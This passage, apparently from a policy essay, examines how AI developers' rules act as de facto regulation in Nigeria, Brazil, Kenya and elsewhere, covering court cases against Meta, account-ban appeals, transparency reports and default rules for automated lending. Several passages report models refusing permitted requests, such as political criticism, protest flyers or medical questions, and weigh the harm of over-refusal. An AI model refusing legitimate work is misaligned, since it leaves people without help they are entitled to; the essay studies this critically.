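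The country's data protection commission had a separate case against Meta, which ended in a court-approved settlement in 2025. Meta agreed to support a two-year programme, which the commission launched in June 2026, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported. The programme covers training for data protection officers, public awareness campaigns and research on subjects such as AI. The commission says the settlement does not limit its powers. But officials who depend on a company's support for training and research may hesitate before taking it to court again.

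Nigerian courts have also heard claims from users. On 25 September 2026, a High Court judge in Lagos ruled that Meta had violated six applicants' privacy by profiling them for advertising. Meta had argued that its terms of service made the profiling a contractual necessity, but the judge held that accepting general terms is not consent to profiling. In *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*, Rijo (2026) calculated that the damages were 0.05% of what the applicants had asked for. The judge also gave Meta until 20 November to file an affidavit showing that its data processing in Nigeria complied with the law. Meta can appeal.

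This ruling suggests that a user's click on "accept" will not settle every question about personal data in a Nigerian court. That matters for AI developers because they rely on similar terms, though the ruling does not affect their lists of prohibited uses.

Courts ruled for Meta in other Nigerian cases. A court in Delta State dismissed a US$25 million privacy suit because the applicant had too little evidence (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). In June, a federal court threw out a 60 billion naira penalty that the advertising regulator had imposed on Facebook's Nigerian company. Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* reported that the regulator had exceeded its legal powers and denied the company a fair hearing.

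On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI models, with a fine of R$50,000 (about US$9,000) for each day of non-compliance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Faces Suspension of AI Data Training in Brazil*. A year of non-compliance would have cost Meta only about US$3.3 million, so the fine alone probably doesn't explain why it cooperated.

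The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August 2024, after approving Meta's compliance plan. According to Digital Policy Alert, Meta promised to notify Facebook and Instagram users, tell them about their right to object, and exclude data from minors' accounts. The notices began on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Brazil* (2024). The latest entry in Digital Policy Alert's timeline, dated 30 August, still lists the case as under investigation.

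The ANPD has become more active since then. In August 2026, it announced a fine of R$153.7 million against TikTok for failing to protect children's and teenagers' data (ANPD, 2026). In October, it gave Meta five working days to explain how the company decides to remove posts and block accounts, notifies users and handles appeals, after activists collected more than a thousand reports of such removals and blocks during the election campaign (Macia, 2026, *ANPD cobra Meta por bloqueios e remoção de conteúdos*).

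Brazilian courts have intervened in AI training too. In early November, a court barred Meta from collecting material from news outlets in three press associations to train its models, according to Executive Digest's *Justiça brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA* (2026). InfoMoney's *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização* (2026) reported that Meta's rules had required users to accept its conditions to keep using its platforms. The order is an interim injunction (Alvarenga, 2026, in *Seu Direito Digital*), so the court could still decide differently.

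In Kenya, the main question has been whether local courts can hear a case against Meta. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society group, allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the Tigray war. One of the Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg, is the son of a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed after Facebook posts targeted him. Meta replied that the dispute was contractual and that its terms required such disputes to be heard in American courts.

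The High Court rejected that argument in a ruling that the Katiba Institute dates to 3 April 2025. It found that the petition raised constitutional questions that went beyond a contract, and referred them to a bench of at least three judges. One question is whether a company can be liable for human rights violations when its AI systems amplify harmful content, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025).

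The court has not yet ruled on whether Meta did anything wrong. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the court scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026 on whether the petitioners could add new evidence. Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has in effect taken Meta's side.

### What fines, blocks and lawsuits can change

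These authorities can block a service, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok. They can also fine a company, stop a particular use of personal data, or hear a claim even if the company's terms require it to be brought in California. In Brazil, an order changed what Meta told its users and whose data it could use for training.

Each tool has limits. In July 2026, Kenya's High Court struck down a state committee's power to block websites without court approval, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The ruling protects free expression, but it also means that officials in Nairobi could not lawfully use that power to block a chatbot as quickly as officials in Jakarta did. Governments may also face diplomatic pressure. In February 2026, the US State Department instructed its diplomats to oppose other countries' "data sovereignty" initiatives, according to Calixto's *AI governance rules are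 being written without you*.

Lawsuits also depend on a connection to the country. The Kenyan court took account of a centre in Nairobi where contractors had reviewed Facebook posts, and the Nigerian advertising regulator had a local Facebook company to penalise. A country's courts and regulators have much less basis for acting against an AI developer with no office, contractors or advertising business there.

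None of these actions set a model's everyday behaviour. No authority in the three countries told a developer which medical questions its model should answer in Swahili or when the model should write a protest flyer. Lawsuits move too slowly to settle such questions well. The petitioners in Kenya filed their case in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI has since replaced the models behind ChatGPT many times, and the court has not reached the merits.

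Calixto argues that a country can build a sophisticated data protection framework and still govern only the surface of AI systems, because contracts and security decisions made elsewhere determine how they work. This is too pessimistic about data, given what the ANPD obtained from Meta, but closer to the truth about models' answers and refusals.

But the limit comes more from a lack of leverage and expertise than from the nature of law. China requires its developers to restrict political content, and they train their models accordingly. The ANPD is building some of the expertise a democratic government would need. Its enforcement staff ran repeated tests on Grok, according to an ANPD document that also applies Brazil's general data protection law to the images and text such systems generate. The agency has also begun to monitor whether providers of AI applications are ready to comply with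 a 2026 decree that gives them new duties. Indonesia and Malaysia, by contrast, reopened access to Grok largely on X's assurances.

Few countries could easily copy this. The ANPD had 218 people in September 2025, including contractors and interns, many times the staff that Bangladesh's proposed data authority is likely to start with. Most of the cases concern Meta's social networks, so they are only indirect evidence of how courts and regulators would deal with OpenAI or Anthropic. Nigeria may soon provide a more direct test. In July 2026, after a petition from media organisations, its president told the consumer regulator to investigate AI platforms along with Meta, Google and X (allAfrica's *Nigeria*, 2026).

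### Where company rules act as regulation

The evidence suggests that the rules developers build into hosted chatbots act much like regulation for individuals and small organisations, in everyday uses that no local authority supervises. The effect is stronger when the most popular chatbots share the same rule. The original thesis, that company rules regulate AI where the state does not, is therefore too broad.

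Developers' usage policies and model defaults act as de facto regulation for questions about health, conversations with companion characters, sexualised images and ordinary writing, including political writing. They do not play this role for live facial recognition, because a police force can buy specialised software, or for how companies handle personal data in countries such as Brazil and Nigeria, where authorities have shown they will enforce their own law.

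The term "de facto regulation" best fits the situation of people who use a free app with its default settings. It fits less well for small businesses that build on one company's model and can't afford to switch or run their own. A bank with engineers can choose an open-weight model, and a government that OpenAI regards as a partner can negotiate, so company rules constrain both much less.

The thesis best fits middle-income countries such as Indonesia. It matters less for now in the poorest countries, where most people are still offline. But a country can regulate one use of AI and leave another to the companies. Brazil's regulator changed how Meta uses data for training, but developers still decide most of what chatbots will answer there. Even in Britain, Ofcom's investigation did not cover Grok's standalone app, which left xAI to set many of the app's limits.

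## Who can hold the companies to account, and what would make their rules legitimate

People who use a free chatbot with its default settings are the most constrained by company rules and have the weakest means of challenging a company's decision. Suppose OpenAI closes the account of a student in Lagos because its software mistook her chemistry homework for an attempt to make poison. The same contract would apply to a student in Dhaka, because OpenAI has one for consumers in most of the world and another for those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

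### From a closed account to a remedy

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside Europe, the company can close an account if it determines that the user broke its rules, the law requires closure, or the user's activity could cause harm. It promises advance notice only when it closes an account for inactivity. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page (updated May 2026), the company "may" tell the user its reasons and "may" reassess the decision if the user appeals. OpenAI promises to reverse the decision if the appeal succeeds, but the page sets no deadline and mentions no independent reviewer.

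If the appeal fails, the student must try to settle the dispute informally for 60 days before she can start arbitration. In arbitration, a retired judge or a lawyer licensed in California decides the case privately, outside the courts, and hearings take place by video where possible. She could have opted out within 30 days of opening her account, but few people expect a legal dispute that early. Opting out would also have meant going to court in San Francisco, which is harder from Lagos than attending a video hearing.

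A user who won an arbitration against OpenAI would recover little money. OpenAI caps damages at US$100 or the fees the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, so a subscriber paying US$20 a month could recover at most US$240. The arbitrator also could not order OpenAI to change its rules for everyone. The user would have to ask a San Francisco court for that kind of order after the arbitration ended. If the same software error closed 1,000 Nigerian accounts, the users could not bring a class action. If they all hired the same lawyers, the arbitration company would handle their claims in groups of up to 50.

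OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* give a consumer in Paris better protection at almost every step.

| | Lagos or Dhaka | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for closing an account | OpenAI "determines" that a ground applies | OpenAI must act "reasonably and objectively" |
| Advance notice | Only for inactive accounts | Reasonable efforts, with some exceptions |
| Internal appeal | To OpenAI | To OpenAI |
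| Where to bring a claim | Arbitration, or San Francisco courts after opting out | Local courts |
| Governing law | California | The law where the user lives |
| Damages | Capped at 12 months' fees or US$100 | No fixed cap for consumers |

The internal appeal is the same in both contracts, so the European's main advantage is access to a local court afterwards, which British users also have. British consumer law is a likelier reason for this than a European subsidiary, because British users contract with the same Delaware company as the student in Lagos. Europeans lose the advantage when they use ChatGPT for business, because an addendum restores California law, the San Francisco courts and the damages cap.

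OpenAI also has extra procedures for some countries with online safety laws. British users get a complaint form, and OpenAI aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days. Australians can take concerns about the company's compliance to a public regulator, eSafety, according to OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act*. The company's moderation page also links to information about a Brazilian child-protection law, but has no links for Nigeria or Bangladesh.

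A formal procedure doesn't guarantee a response, even in Europe. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and submitted 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's form for EU users. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test covered reports of harmful content, so appeals against closed accounts may fare better.

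The student might still persuade a Nigerian court to hear her. OpenAI limits its liability only as far as the law in her country permits, and courts in Lagos and Nairobi have refused to treat Meta's terms as decisive on privacy and constitutional rights. But a dispute over a closed account is mainly about contract, where courts usually give a company's terms more weight, and a lawyer would probably cost her far more than she could recover.

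If ChatGPT had refused her chemistry question and left her account open, she would have even less recourse. OpenAI's listed enforcement actions include warnings, account restrictions and limits on sharing content, but not refusals by the model, so she would have no obvious decision to appeal. OpenAI provides the service "as is" and does not promise that the model will answer. She could send feedback, which OpenAI may use however it likes. Most users probably encounter the company's rules through refusals, so much of OpenAI's power over them falls outside the appeals process.

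### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic's business terms divide the world in a similar way, but the company publishes figures on its bans and appeals. Between July and December 2024, it banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans (Anthropic, 2025). In the following six months, it banned only 690,000 accounts but received almost as many appeals, 35,000 (Anthropic, 2025).

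Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). According to company figures given by No AI Lockout, a website about closed AI accounts, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in that period and reversed 1,700 bans. Between 3% and 5% of bans led to an appeal, and in the two periods with figures on reversals, about 3% to 4% of appeals succeeded.

A low success rate for appeals could mean that Anthropic rarely bans anyone by mistake or that its reviewers rarely admit mistakes. Many banned accounts probably belonged to spammers and fraudsters who never meant to appeal. Someone in Dhaka with good grounds for an appeal may also give up because the process is unfamiliar or in a foreign language. These totals aren't broken down by country, so they cannot show whether the process works equally well for everyone.

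### What the companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. The drop partly reflects a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Companies also seem to have become less cooperative, since only seven agreed to submit reports on their own practices, half as many as the year before.

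Five indicators on usage policies cover who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the company enforces the policy, how often it does so and whether its rules vary by region. Anthropic met all five, Google four, OpenAI three and Meta two. All 13 companies met the first two, which implies that Meta missed the three on enforcement and regional differences.

The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn a point by clearly describing a bad process. The 2025 edition is also less useful for studying accountability because it dropped the indicators on whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals. In 2024, Klyman could still count how many developers disclosed these practices. The new indicators cover enforcement statistics and regional variation, which also matter to users in Lagos, but they don't show whether a banned user can appeal.

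Companies disclose much less about who uses their models than about what they prohibit. On average, they met only 25% of the indicators on usage data, which include statistics by country. DeepSeek, which Microsoft found to be unusually popular in Africa, met none of these and none of the indicators on monitoring after release, such as having a procedure for reporting misuse.

Companies' reports on government requests leave out the requests that matter most here. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 requests for users' conversations and other content between January and June 2026, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests. Anthropic reported no requests of any of these kinds for the first half of 2025. It reports US national security requests separately, after a year's delay and only as a range, which was 0–99 for 2024.

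All of these figures cover government requests for user information, so they would not include a request from Thailand or China for a company to change what its model writes. The EU's Digital Services Act goes somewhat further by requiring OpenAI to report how it responds to government orders about content, according to the cover letter to OpenAI's 2025 report. OpenAI's transparency page links to those EU reports and to an election compliance plan for Brazil, but has no equivalent for Nigeria or Bangladesh.

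### The Oversight Board's recommendations

In its study of political refusals, the Oversight Board asked AI companies for this missing information. It wants them to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training until after release. It also wants each company to publish a policy for handling government demands that conflict with international human rights law.

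The Board thinks users should get a clear notice when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer, and that the notice should name the country and the restriction. It also thinks developers should check at every stage, from choosing training data to testing the finished model, whether the model has accidentally learned to copy restrictive speech laws, and correct it if so. Developers should also explain their approach to the businesses and governments that build on their models. That would help the charity whose writing tool passes on a model's refusals.

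The Board bases these recommendations on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which apply to companies wherever they operate. The principles are not a treaty, so a user in Lagos could not sue OpenAI for ignoring them. But they give the Board a standard that does not depend on whether Nigeria has an AI law.

There is some evidence that notices are practical. In 2024, Meta adopted the Board's earlier advice to tell users why it had removed their posts, including when a government had requested the removal. An AI developer could do the same when a filter blocks an answer because of a Thai law. This would be harder when training has made the model reluctant to criticise a king, because the company may not know the cause and the model's own explanation is unreliable. Notices would reveal deliberate limits much better than accidental ones. The recommended checks during development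 are more promising for finding accidental limits.

Most of the companies have no duty to respond to the Oversight Board. Meta has to answer the Board's recommendations about its own platforms and had responded to 326 of them by December 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Meta can disagree with a recommendation, but its response puts its reasons on record. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that the Board has no formal way to influence the other companies it tested, and that none had publicly shown interest in working with it.

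Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, also called for continuous oversight by independent experts (Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*). The Board has a stake in this proposal, since it would be an obvious candidate for the work and has made clear that it wants a role beyond Meta. Still, it is hard to see how users could trust a company's account of government pressure if nobody outside the company can check it.

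### Fair procedures and the right to rule

If OpenAI adopted all of these ideas and added an independent appeal, the student in Lagos would learn why she lost her account and could get it back. OpenAI would be more accountable because it would have to explain its decisions to the people affected, who could contest them and obtain a remedy. The student could still ask why a company in San Francisco should decide which chemistry questions a Nigerian may ask. That question is about legitimacy, which is a rule-maker's right to rule, not just its power to do so. An elected parliament may have that right even if its country's courts are so slow that citizens can hardly challenge its decisions.

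Legal scholars debated how to hold social media companies to account well before chatbots became popular. In 2018, Kate Klonick called Facebook, Twitter and YouTube the "new governors" of online speech. The companies had developed detailed rules and trained people to apply them, drawing heavily on American legal ideas, but they had little direct accountability to their users. In *Lawless* (2019), Suzor argued that terms of service give platforms almost unlimited discretion. Suzor wanted platforms to accept limits modelled on the rule of law, with clear rules, consistent decisions and a fair process for people who object.

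Refusals to criticise governments do badly by this standard because they are unwritten and inconsistent. OpenAI's ban on live facial recognition does better because anyone can read it, although the company decides on exceptions in private. A company can improve on all of these points without government action. But even if it followed its own rules consistently, it would still be a private company governing people, such as users in Lagos, who had no part in writing those rules.

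Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes this objection in general terms. Abiri defines legitimacy sociologically, as a widespread belief among people that those with power over them exercise it rightfully. Law-like rules and court-like bodies such as the Oversight Board may persuade people that platforms apply their rules fairly, but they don't justify the companies making the rules at all. Abiri argues that such a justification requires public authorship of the rules, a credible link to an identifiable political community, or some convincing substitute.

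Abiri proposes three principles for regulators. Integration means making important rules in institutions that people already treat as authoritative. Familiarity means explaining rules in forms that local people recognise. Contestation means guaranteeing an impartial review that can correct the rule as well as the individual decision. OpenAI's arbitration clause falls short on contestation because the arbitrator can compensate one student but can't change the rule that caused her problem.

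Letting the public write the rules helps the student only if she is part of that public. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Newsday. The ban applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States. At the end of the month, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Mythos 5 returned only to organisations in the United States that the government had approved.

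Unlike Anthropic's usage policy, the ban came from a government that Americans had elected, but a programmer in Dhaka had no more say in the ban than in the policy. Indonesians likewise had no say in the EU law from which OpenAI probably took its surveillance bans. Abiri's argument therefore supports rules that Bangladeshis or Indonesians help to make, but gives little support to rules that a foreign parliament made for its own citizens.

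Rules made by public institutions can also conflict with individual rights. Thai institutions made the law against insulting the king, and many Thais may accept it. If a model enforced that law for users in Thailand, its refusals might count as legitimate in Abiri's sociological sense. But the Oversight Board considers laws that punish criticism of the authorities incompatible with international human rights law. Abiri's definition cannot settle this disagreement because it concerns what people believe about power, not whether they are right.

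### Outside rulers where the state is weak

Integrating AI rules into public institutions is hard where those institutions barely function. The political scientists Stephen Krasner and Thomas Risse, who have studied how outsiders govern in such conditions, use the term "areas of limited statehood" for places or policy fields in which a government cannot implement and enforce its decisions. Indonesia has a functioning state, but by this definition its statehood can still be limited in one field, such as AI.

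In 2014, Krasner and Risse argued that outsiders can sometimes successfully provide rules and services where local governance is absent. They said this depends on whether local people see the outsiders as legitimate, how complex the task is, and whether there are suitable institutions and enough resources. These conditions are useful because some uses of AI meet them better than others.

Penda's tool in Nairobi meets the conditions fairly well because its first large study had official approval, local clinicians were in charge, and managers coached them. A family using a chatbot at home has none of that support, so the chatbot may meet the conditions for a simple task, such as explaining how to treat dehydration, but not for calculating a newborn's drug dose.

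A foreign company is poorly placed to set limits on political criticism. People who disagree about a government are unlikely to accept the same rule on when a model should refuse to criticise it, and writing a rule that works in every country would be very complicated. Such a company is better placed to block sexualised images of strangers, since most people probably accept the aim and three large developers already managed it in Reuters' tests.

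Krasner and Risse mainly explain when governance by outsiders works, so their conditions cannot fully answer the student's question about OpenAI's right to rule. Their work also covers foreign governments and aid organisations, which often negotiate with the state whose people they serve, whereas OpenAI can reach millions of people in a country without an agreement with its government.

### Consent by choosing a product

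Defenders of company rules argue more simply that users consent to them. Nobody has to use ChatGPT, OpenAI treats using it as agreement to its terms, and anyone who dislikes a change can leave. If enough customers leave, the company has a reason to write better rules, and it can respond faster than most parliaments.

A business such as Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform that uses several models, can compare their terms, so its consent has some meaning. Consent means much less for a person whose phone came with DeepSeek as the default chatbot. Yilma and Mutung'u observed that most users of large technology companies' services in Africa do not read the terms.

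Some people affected by these rules, such as the women in Grok's images or a passer-by whom the police misidentify, never agreed to anything. Users also cannot consent to a pattern of refusals that no company has written down. Abiri cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo's point that corporations do not derive their authority from the consent of the governed, even when they adopt fair procedures. An informed customer's choice of a product can justify enforcing ordinary terms against that customer, but not imposing rules on a whole society.

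### Google's money and Nigeria's AI strategy

AI rules written by governments are publicly authored only if those governments are reasonably independent of the companies they regulate. The US$2.1 million that Google committed to Nigeria's AI strategy puts that independence in doubt. Chowdhury and Das point out that the Google report behind the strategy includes a cloud-first policy that directly benefits Google's cloud business. They argue that calling this arrangement "multi-stakeholder collaboration" does not remove the conflict of interest.

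The conflict of interest is clearer than its effect on the strategy. Chowdhury and Das rely on reporting by the journal Just Security for the payment, and they do not show what Nigeria would have decided without it. An independent adviser might also have recommended cloud computing, since building and running data centres is expensive. The strategy does not force anyone to buy from Google, but officials may use it to plan budgets and later laws. A ministry that took a company's money to write a strategy may also hesitate to regulate that company, just as Nigeria's data protection commission might hesitate to regulate Meta after their settlement.

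A ministry with few specialists can't easily refuse all outside help. Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh worked on their policies with Germany's development agency, GIZ, and with UNESCO. GIZ and UNESCO have their own priorities, but neither sells cloud services to the governments it advises. Chowdhury and Das warn, however, that borrowed frameworks do not give a country the staff and systems to apply them.

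A government that does accept company money for its strategy could publish the amount, the company's comments on each draft and the changes officials made in response. Local businesses, journalists and rival suppliers could then judge whether a recommendation served the country or the company. Disclosure would make the government's authorship of the strategy more than a formality, though the conflict of interest would remain.

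### When a flawed rule is better than none

People who worry about private rule-making still have to consider what would happen without it. Women in countries with no law against sexual deepfakes would have gained nothing if OpenAI had waited for their parliaments to act before training ChatGPT to refuse to make such images. OpenAI's weak claim to legitimacy matters less here because the rule protects people from serious harm by others and places little burden on everyone else.

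This argument is weaker where having no rule is a good option. If models did not refuse to write protest flyers about Xi Jinping, users would get the flyers they asked for. In medicine, too many refusals can harm more patients than they protect. A rule's defenders therefore have to show that it prevents more harm than it causes in the country concerned, which is difficult when the company publishes no figures by country.

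A company's rule may be better than nothing and still be worse than one the company could easily have written. OpenAI already promises consumers in Paris that it will act reasonably and objectively before closing their accounts and will usually try to warn them first. It could promise the same to a student in Lagos without waiting for Nigeria to pass a law or hire regulators.

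## Should developers design defaults for places without regulators?

OpenAI could give a student in Lagos the same notice as a consumer in Paris with a simple change to its contract. It is harder to decide what a model should do when a country has no rule for a risky use. Suppose a small lender in a country where nobody supervises credit connects a model to its online application form and wants it to approve or reject each applicant without an employee looking at the result.

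The lender might reach people whom banks ignore, because a model costs little and works in seconds. But it could also turn people away because of their religion or ethnicity, which a model can often infer from a surname or an address even if the application form doesn't include them. The applicant might never learn the reason and would have no regulator to complain to. A careless approval can also leave a family with a debt it can't repay.

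Even a developer with no policy sets a default, because the model will still respond to the lender somehow. Developers can choose a default in at least five ways.

| Approach | What the lender can do | Who mainly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Follow local law only | Let the model approve and reject applicants alone | The lender, until a legislature acts |
| Set one worldwide minimum | Use the model's assessments, with an employee reviewing decisions | The developer |
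| Apply human rights due diligence | Depends on what the developer learns about likely harm | The developer, after consulting people affected |
| Use public input | Depends on what the people consulted prefer | The public, within limits the developer sets |
| Negotiate with the government | Whatever the two sides agree | The government and the developer |

### Following local law only

The best argument for following only local law is that a developer in San Francisco knows little about the lender's market. If the country lets a loan officer reject people without giving a reason, a stricter rule for AI may send applicants back to that officer, who may be more prejudiced than the model.

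OpenAI also worries about imposing its own values. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI wants models to follow a published order of authority instead.

This is a good reason to keep a model from overruling a lender whenever the model disapproves of a loan. It isn't a reason for OpenAI to have no rule on lending, and OpenAI doesn't say it is. The company acknowledges that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves value judgements. Letting the model reject applicants on its own would be one of them.

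The main objection is that the lack of a law rarely means that a government decided to allow something, as Grok's geoblocking showed. Supporters can reply that a visible gap gives a legislature a reason to act, and that a foreign company hides the gap by filling it. That reply is weak for lending, because people who don't know why a lender rejected them are unlikely to demand a law about it.

### One minimum for every country

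OpenAI already applies a worldwide minimum to lenders. It prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including "financial activities and credit", without human review. The lender may therefore ask a model to read applications and recommend decisions, but an employee has to review them.

The terms for individuals outside Europe are stricter. OpenAI forbids these users from using output about a person to make credit decisions about them. A loan officer who pasted an application into a personal ChatGPT account and relied on the answer would break the terms, even if they had checked it carefully.

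Anthropic sets additional requirements for uses that pose an elevated risk to individuals, on top of the prohibitions that apply to everyone. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) clarified these requirements in areas such as health and finance from 12 November. The policy doesn't exclude whole industries, so a lender can be a customer if it meets the conditions.

A worldwide minimum protects applicants immediately and doesn't require the developer to judge every country's government. However, the same rule can be much more expensive in some places than in others, relative to the size of the loans. Suppose a reviewer earns US$15 for an eight-hour day and spends five minutes on each application. Each review then costs about 16 cents, which is 0.03% of a US$500 loan but 3% of a US$5 loan. A fixed cost per application is proportionally largest for the smallest loans, which tend to go to the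 poorest borrowers.

OpenAI's policy doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so the lender could save money by making it meaningless. If the same employee spent 30 seconds on each application, they could confirm 960 decisions a day, probably without finding many mistakes.

Supporters of a minimum can address both problems by making it narrower and clearer. For example, the developer could let the lender approve very small loans automatically but require a proper review of every rejection. This would still leave some borrowers with debts they can't afford, so the lender would also need to cap how much each person can borrow.

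OpenAI tries to limit the number of fixed rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025) has five levels of authority. Nobody outside the company can override rules at the top two levels, "root" and "system", but even hints from the context can override those at the lowest, "guideline". If a user asks a model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, the model can drop its default against swearing.

OpenAI places a short set of "red-line principles" above all of these, and they apply to every deployment. Its models should never help with severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance, and OpenAI will not allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion". A lending system that rejected nearly everyone from one ethnic group might violate these principles, but a system that rejected applicants from that group somewhat more often than others might not, although it could affect many more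 people.

### Human rights due diligence

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask a company to find out how its activities could harm people's rights, act to prevent the harm, check whether its measures work and report on what it has done. This process, called human rights due diligence, gives the developer a way to work out a rule for the lender rather than a ready-made one.

The developer could begin by asking local borrowers' groups whom lenders usually exclude. It could then give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's surname, and compare the decisions. If people from one community got fewer loans, the developer could require lenders to hide names from the model, or stop offering the model for credit decisions until it fixed the problem. It would repeat the test after each new release.

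Under this approach, developers don't treat the absence of a law as permission. In its policy brief, the Global Network Initiative says the causes of harm from AI include a lack of laws that protect rights and a lack of state capacity to apply them. It also argues that much work on AI ethics and safety relies on broad concepts that give companies no clear guidance on human rights, while international law offers norms that countries already share.

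Those norms leave a lot to decide. A ban on discrimination doesn't determine how many creditworthy people a lender may reject by mistake, or whether faster loans justify more errors. The developer also investigates itself, and it has an interest in finding its product acceptable. And no company can study every use of its models in every country.

Supporters can reply that a developer doesn't have to study every country from scratch. It could study automated lending once for a group of countries with no credit supervision, then test each country's surnames and languages separately. It could start with uses that do serious or irreversible harm. If it published the tests, local researchers could repeat them to check the company's results.

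### Asking the public

A developer could also ask the people its models affect how those models should behave. Borrowers in the lender's country might prefer a quick automatic approval but want a person to check any rejection. Consulting them would give them a say in defaults that, without a local regulator, a foreign company would otherwise set alone.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an early attempt to compare people's preferences with the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including India, Kenya and South Africa, each reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual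 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure supports OpenAI's rules less strongly than it seems to. OpenAI chose the prompts and prepared the answers. The model that applied the rules had also already learned from data about human preferences, so its agreement with the participants may partly reflect that training rather than the rules.

The sample was also thin outside the United States. About a third of the participants lived in the US, while the other 18 countries averaged around 37 people each, and everyone had to be able to read English. A sample like that can reveal a problem OpenAI had missed, but it can't establish what Kenyans want.

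OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change rules at higher levels of authority. Participants therefore had the least influence over the rules that users can't change, which most resemble regulation. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

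The company acknowledged that a largely automated process might not provide enough legitimacy, and that no single default would satisfy people who disagree. It suggested that future work could produce several sets of defaults based on different values.

Even a much larger survey could lead to bad defaults for lending, because most borrowers might be happy with a system that wrongly rejects a small minority, who would be outvoted. OpenAI's participants also judged individual answers without weighing wider social effects. A developer could respond by consulting rejected applicants separately and by using public preferences as a guide, within minimum standards that apply worldwide. The majority could then choose between faster and more careful lending, but could not vote to exclude an ethnic group.

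Companies already listen to some people more than others. Anthropic updates its usage policy each year in response to customer feedback and its models' new abilities. The lender can send feedback as a customer, but the loan applicants it rejects usually aren't customers.

### Letting governments negotiate

Governments have a better claim to speak for a country than a survey panel does, at least where people can vote them out. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) explains how the company plans to adapt its models to individual countries. Only a few countries can build leading models, and OpenAI says many other governments want to shape an existing model without having to build their own.

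OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods, and was exploring pilots with other countries. OpenAI's red lines apply to all such versions. Within ChatGPT, localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the answer must state what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI also promises to identify any information it has added.

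These promises partly conflict. The October 2025 Model Spec exempts legal compliance from its rule that localisation must not override higher principles. If a law bans reporting on a ruling family's wealth, an answer that omits the subject has changed in substance, even with a notice attached. The notice is still valuable because users learn from it that they need another source for the missing facts.

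The promise of a notice also covers only OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages businesses and organisations that build on its models to follow the same principles, but doesn't require it. It points out that users can always use ChatGPT instead, but that doesn't help much if their government has blocked ChatGPT.

Talks in the United Arab Emirates have tested this approach much more than the Estonian pilot did. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026), citing Semafor, reports that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version of ChatGPT that would use the local Arabic dialect and restrict content according to Emirati law. One person involved told Semafor that a key goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy’s".

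If OpenAI offered that version as its own product, such a political line would be hard to reconcile with the company's rule on the balance of facts. If G42 ran it as a separate product, the rule might not apply. OpenAI planned to keep the standard ChatGPT available in the country and to tell users when Emirati law limited an answer. Emiratis would then have a more neutral alternative, if they knew about it and the government kept allowing it.

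OpenAI also had financial reasons to accommodate its partner. eWeek reported that MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, had bought a stake in OpenAI in October 2025, and that OpenAI was involved in a huge data centre project in the Emirates. Few governments could offer as much, though these deals don't show that money changed the terms.

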